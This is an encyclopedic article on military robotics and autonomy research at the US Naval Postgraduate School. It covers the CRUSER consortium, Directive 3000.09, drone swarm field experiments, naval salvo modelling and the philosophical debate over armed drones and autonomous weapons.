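# Military AI and autonomy at the Naval Postgraduate School

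## The school and its robotics consortium, CRUSER

The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) in Monterey, California, is the graduate university of the US Navy. Most of its students are serving officers who take a master's degree, or less often a doctorate, and then return to duty. The school has long researched unmanned systems, which are aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles that carry no one aboard and are controlled remotely or by their own software. Since 2011 it has brought much of that research together in the Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER), which is both a network of interested people and a fund for projects.

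### Students, theses and sponsors

On 27 March 2026 the school awarded 183 degrees to 181 people. DVIDS (2026), the US military's news distribution service, counted 72 graduates from the Navy, 26 from the Marine Corps, 17 from the Army, six from the Air Force and one from the Space Force, plus 25 civilians and 34 officers from 22 other countries. Four graduates earned doctorates, and 59 were distance-learning students. The winter class is usually the smallest of the year.

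Officers often choose thesis subjects from their own service's problems. In early 2013 the Naval Postgraduate School described two such projects on unmanned systems. J.B. Zorn, a Coast Guard lieutenant, was looking for unmanned vehicles that could take over Coast Guard jobs, from inspecting hulls to finding and cleaning up oil spills. Gary Lazzaro, a Navy commander at the business school, compared the staffing needs of manned and unmanned squadrons. He estimated that five UCLASS aircraft, an unmanned type the Navy then planned to fly from carriers, would cost $29.4 million to $61.4 million less in manpower than five F/A-18 Hornets. The Navy later dropped the UCLASS plan, so nobody could check the estimate against a working squadron.

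Military offices sponsor studies, degree places and research programmes at the school, and they have a say in what it studies. The consortium's 2012 annual report, *Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER)* (Englehorn, 2012), lists workshops that sponsors had requested on undersea weapons and on self-propelled semi-submersibles, boats that ride almost entirely below the surface. CRUSER also needs its sponsor's approval for each year's activities. This sponsorship keeps the research close to the fleet's questions, but it also keeps some of the results out of public view. In summer 2012, for example, a campaign analysis class studied the use of unmanned underwater vehicles as forward sensors for submarines and as weapons carriers in a major war at sea. The school published a description of the exercise but restricted access to the numbers.

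### Remote control, autonomy and Directive 3000.09

Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle from a distance and, if it carries weapons, decides whether to fire. Autonomy means that software does some of this work, to varying degrees. For example, an aircraft may hold its altitude and follow a route by itself while a person watches the camera feed and controls the weapon.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), its definitions depend on what the human operator does about choosing and attacking targets, and hardly at all on how advanced the machine is. There are three categories:

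- With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target or group of targets and the weapon carries out the attack. Some guided missiles work this way after launch.
- With a human-supervised autonomous weapon, software selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can stop it.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person.

The directive bans none of these, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper explained that what counts as "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the setting. The rule does not require manual control, so a commander who decides when, where and why to release a weapon, and who understands its limits, may comply.

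Developers must also test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for input. If machine learning changes how the system operates, developers must test it again. For weapons that fall under the senior review, three top officials must give approval before formal development and three must give it before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

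The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but not mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. The exclusion of unarmed vehicles matters at NPS because an underwater glider that measures the ocean or a boat that carries spare parts needs no review under the directive, however autonomous it is.

The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until the start of September, to issue another update and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would write the human-judgment requirement and the review process into law. To meet the requirement under the draft, operators would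 have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets.

### How CRUSER began and what it costs

In February 2011 Robert Work, then Under Secretary of the Navy, told the school to create a community of interest on unmanned systems for the whole Department of Defense, so that different services and laboratories could exchange results. CRUSER started the following month. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, it began with seven members and had more than 250 within thirty days of opening its website. Englehorn put the membership at just over 800 in September 2012. Membership passed 1,000 in February 2013 and 2,500 in September 2015 (Englehorn, 2015, *Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER) FY15 Annual*).

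Growth then slowed. CRUSER's website later counted 2,966 members, fewer than 500 more than in 2015. Members come from the armed services, government agencies, companies and universities. Joining commits them to very little, since they get a newsletter and can attend a monthly meeting remotely. The membership figure therefore indicates roughly how many people receive CRUSER's news, and far fewer do research with its money.

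CRUSER's original budget plan, modest by Pentagon standards, rose from $200,000 in fiscal year 2011, which began in October 2010, to $1.4 million in 2012, $3 million in 2013 and $5 million in each of the next three years. In 2012 CRUSER gave seed grants to eight faculty members. The $1.4 million also had to cover staff, workshops and student travel, so the average grant must have been well under $175,000 if spending followed the plan. By 2015 the list of funded work had grown to 26 research projects and ten teaching projects. One group ran underwater vehicles beneath ice, another worked on wireless charging for aircraft batteries, and a third measured the glow of marine organisms to help submarines get through minefields.

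CRUSER is one of several channels for robotics money at the school. In July 2020 the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's research library, awarded the company Adams Communication and Engineering Technology a $42 million contract to support the school's work on robotics and autonomous systems. Seapower's *DTIC Awards Navy Postgraduate School Contract for Unmanned, Robotics Research* explains that a sponsor sends a funded project to the school, which then places an order on the contract for the help it needs. The $42 million went to the contractor and is not part of CRUSER's budget. Ray Buettner, a professor at the school, told sponsors that the Navy's laboratories had plenty of scientists and engineers but lacked the experience of the school's military students.

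The Office of Naval Research currently funds the consortium through its Code 32. The Naval Postgraduate School's *About the Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER)*, from 2024 or later, describes a consortium with about 3,000 members, a seed research programme, field experiments and a graduate certificate in robotics engineering. The school also credits its researchers with submitting 45 patents and delivering 100 "UAV solutions" (unmanned aerial vehicles) to the fleet over more than 13 years. These are CRUSER's own counts of its output, and they do not show whether the inventions were put into use, or whether units flew the aircraft on operations or did their jobs better with them.

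### From workshop to field test

CRUSER organises much of its work into "innovation threads", each lasting about two years. A thread begins with a workshop, now the annual Warfare Innovation Continuum workshop, where junior officers and young engineers spend three days inventing ways to use new technology in an imagined future conflict. CRUSER's leaders pick the ideas that seem worth pursuing. At a technical meeting the following spring, researchers propose how those ideas might work, and the best proposals go on to prototypes and field tests.

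The first thread started in September 2011 with three teams of students and young engineers and one team of more experienced faculty and engineers. CRUSER's leaders chose five areas from the teams' ideas, including defence against unmanned aircraft and attack without explosives. A three-day meeting in May 2012 followed with eleven presentations, and Englehorn named three concepts for field experiments in fiscal year 2013. One was a network of underwater sensors, already part of a programme of sea trials with Singapore. Another, digital semaphore, would let units exchange messages by showing QR codes to each other's cameras, which gives an enemy no radio signal to detect. The third was the aerial combat swarm, in which one group of unmanned aircraft would fight another.

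The swarm idea had a military purpose. In May 2012 Timothy Chung, CRUSER's director of research and education, spoke on defeating an attack by many small aircraft with "aerial battle bots". A ship or base that fires an expensive missile at every cheap aircraft may run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of aircraft, so it makes sense to look for a defence that is also cheap and numerous. Chung's new robotics laboratory opened that June with a team of interns and was test-flying within three months. By autumn 2015 the school had flown a swarm of fifty unmanned aircraft, which Englehorn called the world's first autonomous swarm of that size.

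In the summary of the 2015 report, Englehorn credits the fifty-aircraft flight to research that CRUSER funded and to methods for managing flight risk that the researchers developed with the Naval Air Systems Command, the Navy's aviation authority. The summary doesn't mention the workshop, but the subject and the people overlap enough that the workshop probably had some influence. Getting from the first idea to the flight took about four years, twice the nominal length of a thread, and flying fifty aircraft together is much easier than winning a fight with them.

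The second workshop, in September 2012, brought nearly fifty people to Monterey to work on undersea warfare. Six teams proposed decoy fleets of unmanned boats, tags that would attach to a ship's hull and report its position, substances to clog an enemy ship's condensers, and an underwater "garage" where vehicles could dock and recharge. CRUSER also considered whether military robots should exist at all. In January 2012 it helped run a two-day symposium at the Pentagon on the law and ethics of these robots, ten months before the first version of Directive 3000.09 appeared.

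### The case for many small craft

Several of these ideas assume that a large number of small, cheap vehicles can do what a few expensive ships do now. Wayne Hughes, a retired Navy captain who taught at the school and attended the final briefings of the 2011 workshop, had given that assumption a mathematical form. Hughes's salvo model describes what happens when ships fire missiles at each other in a single exchange:

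ships lost = (incoming missiles − missiles stopped) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

A fleet loses no ships if it stops every missile, and it cannot lose more ships than it has. Suppose twelve missiles are heading for two ships, each of which can stop three missiles and survive one hit but not two. Together the ships stop six missiles, and the other six get through. That is enough to sink three ships, so both are lost. If the same twelve missiles were heading for four such ships, the ships would stop all twelve and could fire back with twice as many missiles as two ships could.

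Making the two ships tougher helps less. If each needed four hits instead of two, six missiles would still get through and the fleet would lose one and a half ships, with one sunk and one half disabled. Doubling each ship's defences would save both but add nothing to their attack. Adding ships improves both attack and defence and also spreads the damage. Hughes concluded more generally that if one fleet has twice as many ships as its enemy, each enemy ship needs twice the firepower, twice the defence and twice the toughness to make the exchange even.

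In the model, all the ships in a fleet are identical and every incoming missile is well aimed. The attacker spreads its missiles evenly over the targets, and the defenders divide the incoming missiles among themselves without gaps or duplication. Damage is exactly proportional to hits, and luck plays no part. Above all, each of the four ships in the example has the same defences and toughness as each of the two, which is rarely true of small craft. If four small boats could each stop only one missile and a single hit disabled a boat, eight of the twelve missiles would get through and all four boats would be lost.

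Small craft therefore need some other advantage, such as being hard to find. In June 2012, students at the school worked on a plan to use such craft in the South China Sea, starting from a study by Hughes and Jeff Kline, CRUSER's first director. They added two classes of small vessel to the fleet, missile boats and patrol craft, and designed a chain of command for the scattered force. The missile boats were meant partly to complicate the enemy's targeting. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to unmanned boats, because a commander can accept losing them without losing a crew.

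### Field experiments, simulations and wargames

The school can test some of these assumptions in the field at Joint Interagency Field Experimentation (JIFX), which it runs every quarter, usually at Camp Roberts, a National Guard base in central California with its own airfield, restricted airspace and a mock town. *A Brief History of the NPS Field Experimentation Program* (Oros, 2014) traces the series to 2002, when the first experiments used unmanned aircraft to help naval special forces rescue downed pilots. A master's thesis on linking soldiers, vehicles and sensors by radio then led to a decade of joint work with US Special Operations Command. The programme began with $300,000 and grew to $28 million. One event in 2011 drew 750 people and 64 experiments.

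Participants do not sell anything at JIFX, and failure is acceptable. *JIFX Continues to Help DOD, Academia Explore Limits of New Technology* (Schehl, 2018) describes a trial that August by Carnegie Mellon University. The team put a helicopter tail in a pile of rubble to simulate a crash and had an unmanned aircraft look for it from 500 metres away. The aircraft's software could pick out colours, shapes and textures but had no prior model of that helicopter. An operator clicked on the interesting parts of an image, and the aircraft flew towards them, kept them in view as its angle changed, and gradually learned to tell the object from its background. Schehl gives no success rate, so the account is better evidence of how the method works than of how reliable it is. The team had come to twelve JIFX events because its own campus could not offer the airspace or radio frequencies it needed.

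The school's SEED Center (Simulation Experiments and Efficient Designs) studies battles on computers, because field tests are slow and nobody can stage a real missile battle. Its researchers use a method called data farming. They run a simulated battle many times, changing many inputs at once, such as the number of boats, their speed and the range of their sensors, and then work out which inputs decided the result. Ten inputs with five settings each make nearly ten million combinations, too many to run, so the researchers choose a much smaller set, spaced to cover the whole range. In 2015 CRUSER paid for data-farming workshops to apply the technique to research on unmanned systems.

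The MOVES Institute (Modeling, Virtual Environments and Simulation) also builds simulations, and it works on wargames, in which people make the decisions and deal with their opponents' moves. A wargame can reveal a plan that no programmer thought to include, but a single game with a handful of players is weak evidence about who would win a real battle. Unmanned systems are hard to model with either method because the designer has to decide in advance how well a machine will behave when its radio link fails. CRUSER helped run a wargame on future unmanned naval systems in 2011, and in 2015 it funded a study of how the Navy's analytical simulations represent such systems.

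In the school's most striking recent trial, an unmanned surface vessel docked by itself with the warship USS Essex while the ship was moving, during the 2026 Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC) multinational naval exercise. The *August 2026 News Roundup* (2026) from the NPS Foundation, a private body that supports the school, called this a world first. The school's manufacturing consortium, CAMRE, rather than CRUSER, oversaw the trial, with Splash Industries and FLEETWERX as partners. The small vessel had to match the course and speed of a far larger ship, and one success does not show how often it could do so in rough water. The vessel brought parts made ashore and took away components the crew had made on board. In the resupply demonstration at the same exercise, the team made critical parts and delivered them by autonomous transport in less than 24 hours.

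## The ethics of remote and autonomous killing

Philosophers at NPS have publicly debated the ethics of armed unmanned aircraft since 2010. Bradley Strawser, who teaches ethics to officers at the school, holds that commanders can have a duty to use armed drones, which are remotely piloted. He later co-wrote a paper against autonomous weapons, which select their own targets. George Lucas, then also a professor at the school, thought the language of ethics had confused the whole debate.

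### A duty to use drones

Strawser made his case in a 2010 article, "Moral Predators". It rests on what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes in full. Suppose a commander orders a soldier to achieve some good goal. Other things being equal, the commander must choose a means that does not violate justice or make the world worse. The means must also not expose the soldier to lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that nothing safer could. Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, breaks the argument into steps:

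1. In pursuing a justified goal, we must keep the risk to our soldiers as low as we can without giving up something more important.
2. Sending a drone instead of conventional forces usually lowers that risk.
3. Sending a drone usually gives up nothing more important.
4. Sending a drone is therefore sometimes a duty.

Few people dispute the first step of the argument, that a police chief who has a bomb-disposal robot but sends in an officer anyway has done something wrong. Some critics worry that drone crews suffer in other ways, and Olsthoorn notes that they can develop post-traumatic stress or moral injury, a lasting distress over what they have done. Jenkins answers that this harm is surely smaller than what could happen to people sent on the same mission in person. Most of the debate is therefore about what is lost by using drones.

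Many people feel it is unfair to kill someone who cannot hit back. Strawser answers that artillery and cruise missiles already allow this, and that if the goal is just, there is nothing wrong with reaching it more safely. A deeper version of the objection rests on the view that soldiers may kill each other because each puts the other in danger, so a war fought only with drones would remove the justification along with the risk. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing* credits a book by Renic with a careful argument of this sort, but objects that Renic confuses unequal risk with wrongdoing. The laws of war support Strawser's position, since they have never required soldiers to be in danger when they fire.

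The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks soldiers show that they seriously intend to spare civilians by accepting some danger to themselves. In the 1999 Kosovo war NATO lost nobody while about 500 civilians died, and the ethicist Martin Cook observed that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. A drone can fly low and slowly with nobody aboard. Olsthoorn argues that if this helps its operators tell fighters from civilians more reliably, insisting on manned aircraft would endanger both soldiers and civilians just to prove the soldiers' valour.

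Drones may also make governments quicker to use force. Van der Linden (2016) points out in *Arguments against Drone Warfare* that President Obama announced the American intervention in Libya without asking Congress to authorise it, partly because no troops had to fight on the ground. Jenkins replies that making force politically easier to use is sometimes welcome, for example if it had led another country to stop the Rwandan genocide in 1994, and that each decision to use force needs its own judgment. Judging each case separately works for a commander with a particular mission to carry out, but less well for a government deciding whether to build a drone fleet, because the fleet may change how often it goes to war, and Strawser's own principle excludes means that make the world worse. Olsthoorn adds that a drone may kill fewer civilians than a manned aircraft on the same mission, but it kills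 more than if there had been no mission. The United States used drones in Pakistan and Yemen, where sending manned aircraft was out of the question.

Whether drones spare civilians is a factual question, and the counts disagree. For 2010, the New America Foundation counted 122 CIA strikes in Pakistan and 16 civilian deaths, according to Gross's *The New Way of War* (2016). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose data van der Linden uses, counted 128 strikes and between 89 and 197 civilian deaths. The dead are hard to classify, especially after "signature strikes", in which the CIA attacked men because they fitted the profile of a militant. By the Bureau's minimum figures, the civilian share of deaths fell from about 22 per cent in 2009 to almost zero in 2013. Van der Linden takes this as a sign that the CIA was careless at first, since a precise weapon does not help if its users pick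 the wrong person. Neither count compares drones with manned aircraft on similar missions, and Strawser's argument depends on that comparison.

Van der Linden's most distinctive objection concerns prolonged surveillance. A drone crew may watch a man for days before killing him. Van der Linden argues that by then they have observed him as a person and not just as a threat, which makes the killing wrong in itself. The constant presence of drones also terrifies people who live below. The *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, which introduces a 2013 collection edited by Strawser, treats the crew's ability to choose whether, when and where to strike as a moral advantage because it allows a better-informed decision. These points can both be true. Long observation helps a crew avoid killing the wrong man, but the fear on the ground is a harm that Strawser's argument must account for.

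### The Guardian interview

In August 2012 the *Guardian* published an interview in which Strawser said of drones, "It's all upside. There's no downside." According to the Foreign Policy Association, he replied there four days later that he was not defending US drone policy. He wrote that anyone who thought the targeted killings were wrong should object to the policy, not to the use of drones to carry it out. He called his claim entirely conditional and said that armed forces should use drones only on just missions, and that an unjust killing stays unjust even if another weapon would have done more harm. According to Drone Wars UK's *Reflecting on the recent rash of writing on morality and drones* (2012), he also said that the newspaper had "misrepresented" his views.

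The correction is consistent with the 2010 article, which assumes a good goal from the start. But Bertram (2012), in *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments*, worried that people outside academia would overlook the condition in such arguments. Someone who hears that drones are justified if they reduce civilian deaths may conclude, without any evidence about the deaths, that drones are justified. Bertram also complained that Strawser's main evidence about civilian deaths was a brochure from an Israeli arms manufacturer.

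The Foreign Policy Association's writer thought a teacher of officers had a particular responsibility to judge the strikes actually taking place. Strawser had told the *Guardian* that the possibility of students misusing his arguments kept him up at night. In an article about the 2013 collection, the Naval Postgraduate School quoted him as saying that the soldiers in his classroom were "hungry for these questions".

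Some students write on the subject themselves. *Brave new warfare autonomy in lethal UAVS* (2012), a student thesis, deals with autonomy in armed unmanned aircraft and mentions CRUSER in its abstract. It is approved for public release. Like any student thesis, it gives the student's own conclusions and is not Navy policy.

### Two objections to autonomous weapons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser thought most philosophical arguments against autonomous weapons lacked substance, and offered two of their own.

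Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out the objection that nobody can turn moral judgment into rules. The reasoning is that robots follow step-by-step instructions that their designers specify in some form. To make a robot judge as a good soldier would, the designers would need an exhaustive list of moral principles, and several moral philosophers argue that no such list is possible. For example, the law requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Deciding whether destroying a particular bridge is worth the danger to a family living beside it takes judgment, and so would applying any further rule about how to apply the first.

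Engineers now train many systems on examples instead of writing out every rule, so the premise about step-by-step instructions is weaker than it looked in 2015. The worry remains, however, because a system trained to imitate people's past decisions may go wrong in a new case, and it may be hard to find out in advance what it has learned.

Purves and colleagues accept that machines could do better than soldiers in some respects. Software might mistake a camera for a gun less often, and fatigue would not make it miss its target. Their objection concerns moral mistakes, in which someone knows the facts but weighs them wrongly.

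The other objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. A racist might join a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group. Even if he obeyed every rule and killed only lawful targets, most of us would be uneasy about sending him. Purves and colleagues conclude that it matters why a soldier kills, as Christian writers on just war have held since Augustine. On the usual philosophical accounts, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or some similar attitude, and a machine has none, so it cannot kill for the right reasons.

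*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the wrong reasons either. Real soldiers sometimes act from hatred or revenge, so a weapon that cannot have bad motives may be preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, have good ones. Two of the three philosophers, Purves and Jenkins, have since conceded that the objection "cuts both ways". With Skerker, they try a different argument in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They suggest that soldiers on both sides have in effect given up their right not to be attacked, but only by opponents who can understand what a human life is worth. A missile officer on a submarine can understand this even though the target is far away, but a machine cannot, so whoever deploys it breaks the agreement. The argument depends on a disputed view of war,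 in which soldiers on the just and unjust sides have equal rights to kill, and it sets aside the case of conscripts.

Strawser's two positions are consistent. His principle requires the safer weapon only if using it does not violate justice, and the 2015 paper gives reasons to think that autonomous weapons violate it in a way that drones with human crews do not. However, the paper does not call for an absolute ban. It accepts that protecting soldiers is a strong argument for autonomous weapons too, and that such benefits could outweigh its objections if the machines made far fewer mistakes than people. The safety benefit is smaller when an autonomous aircraft replaces a drone, because the drone's crew is already safe.

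### Blame and fair risk

The best-known objection to autonomous weapons concerns responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. A person who did this would be tried for war crimes. Sparrow argues that the machine's designers are not responsible, because they built it to learn and act in ways they could not predict. He argues that the commander is not responsible either, just as a commander is not responsible when a subordinate disobeys orders, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Since just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the killing, Sparrow concludes that nobody may use such weapons.

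Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject that conclusion. They compare the machine to a child soldier, who can also make some independent choices but is not fully responsible for them. We readily blame the adults who armed the child. Similarly, commanders and politicians who deploy a weapon they know is not competent for the job are responsible for what it does.

They do accept that some deaths could be nobody's fault. An engineer designs a bridge to a required standard of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. If the engineer used poor concrete, or a driver ignored the weight limit, someone is to blame when the bridge collapses. Nobody is to blame if the cause was a flood expected once in 300 years and building for such a flood would have wasted resources. An autonomous weapon could likewise meet a demanding standard and still attack, say, one civilian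 for every hundred combatants.

Why should the civilians accept that? They never agreed to it, and the soldiers whom the machine replaces get most of the benefit. Simpson and Müller answer with an example about 20 million people who face a risk of death, partly taken from the philosopher James Lenman:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
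| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Help most, endanger some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Help everyone unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Endangering some people to help most saves nine more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it is unfair to the million people whose risk goes up fivefold. Helping everyone unequally raises no one's risk. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could help in this way, by eliminating the soldiers' risk and reducing the civilians' risk. They require that civilians be in less danger than they would be from an all-human force, and that the danger be as low as the technology allows. Governments would have to regulate the design and manufacture of the weapons accordingly.

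This is a better test than asking whether someone is to blame for every death, because it starts from what happens to civilians. But it requires a figure for the danger from human forces, and the Pakistan counts show how hard it is to agree on such figures. It also compares one way of fighting with another without accounting for how often each is used. If autonomous weapons halved the danger to civilians in each operation but led governments to launch three times as many operations, civilians would face 50 per cent more danger overall.

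### Lucas's precepts and the Arkin test

In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas (2013) wanted to take machine morality out of the discussion. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical", he wrote. He argued that a military needs machines that are safe and reliable and whose programming conforms to the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Engineers can design and test for those things without settling what morality is or whether software could have it.

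Lucas's standard is the "Arkin test", named after the roboticist Ronald Arkin. A machine passes if it complies with the law and the rules of engagement at least as reliably as people doing a similar task in similar circumstances. If human crews wrongly attacked civilians in two of every hundred comparable engagements, a machine that did so three times would fail, and one that did so once would pass, but only for that task. Lucas thinks commanders are not just permitted but morally required to use a machine that both complies better than people and reduces the risk to soldiers. This extends Strawser's principle from drones to autonomous weapons.

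The test is one of eleven precepts. The others include these:

- A lawful and justified mission remains so when the military changes the technology, unless the weapon is banned or evil in itself.
- Commanders owe their own forces every possible reduction in risk, but they do not owe the enemy a fair fight.
- Nobody may leave the decision to attack solely to an unmanned system without human oversight, and the operators stay accountable.
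- Developers must measure how well humans do the task before they test the machine against them.
- If a machine malfunctions despite proper care, the victims are entitled to compensation. Developers who wilfully ignore the precepts or falsify tests may face prosecution, including for war crimes.
- Everyone who develops, buys or uses the systems must attend a seminar of at least eight hours and sign a copy of the precepts.

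Even a machine that passes the test by outperforming soldiers is not allowed to make the whole decision without human oversight. This position is close to the Pentagon's requirement of human judgment in Directive 3000.09. Lucas was also one of the NPS researchers who worked on mission orders that software can check against such limits.

The standard requires knowing how often soldiers break the law in each kind of engagement, but armies have no reliable record of this, and soldiers have reasons not to report it. A machine might also match the human average while failing in cases that any soldier would get right, such as when a wounded man tries to surrender in an unusual way. Lucas's condition of "similar circumstances" deals with this only if the tests include those cases.

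### Professional norms or a treaty

Lucas preferred "soft law", an idea he took from the legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues, in which the people who develop and use a technology agree on good practice and write it down. He thought a ban would be premature, because states with little regard for international law would ignore it, and unenforceable rules weaken respect for law in general. A ban might also hold back useful robots, such as those for disaster relief. On responsibility, he argued that existing law can punish the people and organisations that build or use a weapon recklessly.

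That last point answers only part of Sparrow's objection. Criminal law deals with recklessness, but after an unforeseeable malfunction Lucas offers the victims compensation, and no individual has to answer for the deaths. Simpson and Müller would accept this if the weapon met its required standard, but Sparrow would not. He adds in *Robots and respect* that using such weapons fails to respect the enemy's humanity, though he acknowledges that the strongest form of the argument works only if we think of the robot itself as doing the killing. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, the commander can still either show or fail to show respect.

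Van der Linden argues for a treaty banning armed drones and the autonomous weapons that may develop from them. By 2016 Britain and Israel had used armed drones, China and Iran had long-range models, and several other countries were developing their own. Van der Linden expects targeted killing across borders to become more normal as more countries acquire armed drones. A code of practice for American engineers would do little to prevent that. Lucas's doubts about enforcement also apply to his own proposal, because a government that ignores a treaty is unlikely to teach his precepts.

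The 1997 Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel mines is a precedent for a ban. Simpson and Müller, who defend autonomous weapons, cite it as evidence that many states can agree to give up a useful weapon. They add that giving one up is easier before armies depend on it. But the United States, Russia and China, which are among the countries most able to build autonomous weapons, never joined the treaty. American policy still relies mainly on the directive, and Hammerton (2025) argues in *LAWS Need Laws* that such weapons are "only minimally regulated" under it.

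Lucas described his precepts as an emerging consensus, which was optimistic, since Human Rights Watch and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control were both calling for a ban. But the two sides were closer on human oversight than they seemed. Lucas credited his precept on oversight to the philosopher Peter Asaro, one of the committee's founders.

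## Commanding swarms and checking a robot's orders

Engineers trying to meet Lucas's demand for reliable machines face two practical problems. A few people have to direct many vehicles at once, and a commander needs reason to believe a vehicle will obey before sending it out of reach. At NPS, the Advanced Robotic Systems Engineering Laboratory (ARSENL) has worked on directing large groups of vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another group has worked for three decades on checking orders, starting with those for underwater robots.

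### Fifty aircraft and two operators

On 27 August 2015 ARSENL flew fifty unmanned aircraft together at Camp Roberts, where the school holds its JIFX experiments. The laboratory's previous record was thirty, set five weeks before, according to the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015). The aircraft were foam flying wings, 1.45 metres across and weighing 2.5 kilograms. The team built them almost entirely from hobby parts and aimed to spend no more than $1,000 on each, not counting labour.

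Chung, Clement and colleagues (2016) explain in *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* that much of the difficulty was on the ground. At 20 minutes per aircraft, a single station would have needed more than sixteen hours to check fifty aircraft before flight. The team cut the check to under ten minutes and ran three stations in parallel. It prepared 68 aircraft because it had learned to get four ready for every three it wanted to fly.

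The batteries lasted about 50 minutes, so the team had to launch quickly. It launched 51 aircraft in just over 28 minutes, one every 33.5 seconds on average. One behaved strangely and the team landed it by hand, so getting 50 in the air together took an extra launch. The 50 aircraft then flew together for 9 minutes 45 seconds before they began to land.

The laboratory had found that operators using ordinary control stations became overloaded beyond five or six aircraft. The usual remedy, giving each operator a share of the aircraft, requires more operators as the swarm grows, so Chung's team divided the work by function. A "swarm operator" told groups of aircraft what to do, and a "swarm monitor" watched the health of all of them. The operator could broadcast one command to a whole group, and the aircraft worked out their own roles. Two people controlled the swarm in flight, but many more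 prepared, launched and recovered the aircraft.

Each aircraft carried an autopilot, which steered it towards a given point, and a second computer about as powerful as a smartphone, which chose the points. Each aircraft also broadcast its position ten times a second, and the others used these messages to estimate where the whole swarm was. Each aircraft followed the highest member of its group as its leader. This method needs no vote or central computer, but it gives a single leader only if every aircraft in the group identifies the same one as highest, and an aircraft that has missed messages may identify a different one. This was a real risk because the two groups of 25 flew in separate blocks of airspace, and aircraft received fewer messages from the other group than from their own.

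The software also checked that conditions were safe before it started any behaviour. If it detected an unexpected state, such as two conflicting behaviours running at once, it switched off all behaviours and sent the aircraft to circle at a safe position.

The flight tested only simple behaviours. The aircraft followed a leader in formation, and the mission plan kept them apart by giving each its own altitude, 15 metres from the next. Searching, pursuing and avoiding collisions were left for future work. No enemy jammed the radios or shot at the aircraft, and the team kept a separate radio link to each aircraft for emergencies.

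### Swarms with an opponent

The following year, ARSENL added an opponent, flying ten aircraft against ten in a game of capture the flag at Camp Roberts on 3 November 2016. An aircraft captured the other side's flag by landing close enough to it, while defenders tried to "tag" attackers in the air. Duane Davis, a professor in the laboratory, said competition was a way to get people to develop new swarm behaviours. ARSENL planned a match against the Georgia Tech Research Institute for February 2017 and was helping with a contest between the service academies that April. The game tests how well a swarm coordinates while an opponent tries to disrupt it, though tagging an aircraft is much easier than destroying one.

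In 2016 Chung moved to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which also paid for the academies' contest. There he ran OFFSET, a programme on swarms of up to 250 small air and ground robots for fighting in cities.

More recent swarm projects outside the school train software in simulation instead of writing every behaviour by hand. Drewes, Choroszucha and Cruz (2025), in *Use of Simulation to train AI for swarm based underwater behavior*, draw lessons from the 2025 Talisman Sabre military exercise. They work for the contractor SAIC, the underwater-vehicle maker VATN Systems and a Pentagon research office. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Simulation & AI Train UUV Swarms for Autonomous Undersea Warfare* (2025), which appears to cover the same work, describes trials at depths of one to ten metres. The vehicles tracked adversaries and adjusted their behaviour despite delayed messages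 and noise. The team fed the data from each mission back into the simulation. Unlike the 2015 flight, these trials included an adversary and poor communications, but they took place only in shallow water.

### Orders that software can check

Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, trace the school's work on what it calls "ethical control" to Phoenix, a robot submarine about six feet long that the school tested at sea in the mid-1990s. The school's underwater-vehicle group, which worked on such robots, later became its Center for Autonomous Vehicle Research. Phoenix's control software had three layers, modelled on how a submarine's crew divides its work. The designers assumed that the top layer, which stood in for the captain, needed artificial intelligence that could reason in general logic.

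Phoenix worked, but its designers realised they could not, in general, prove that such reasoning would carry out a given mission correctly. For its successor, Aries, they used a much simpler method. They wrote the mission as a chart with a limited number of steps, in which the result of each step determined the next. They could then check every possible outcome to confirm that the vehicle would do what they intended.

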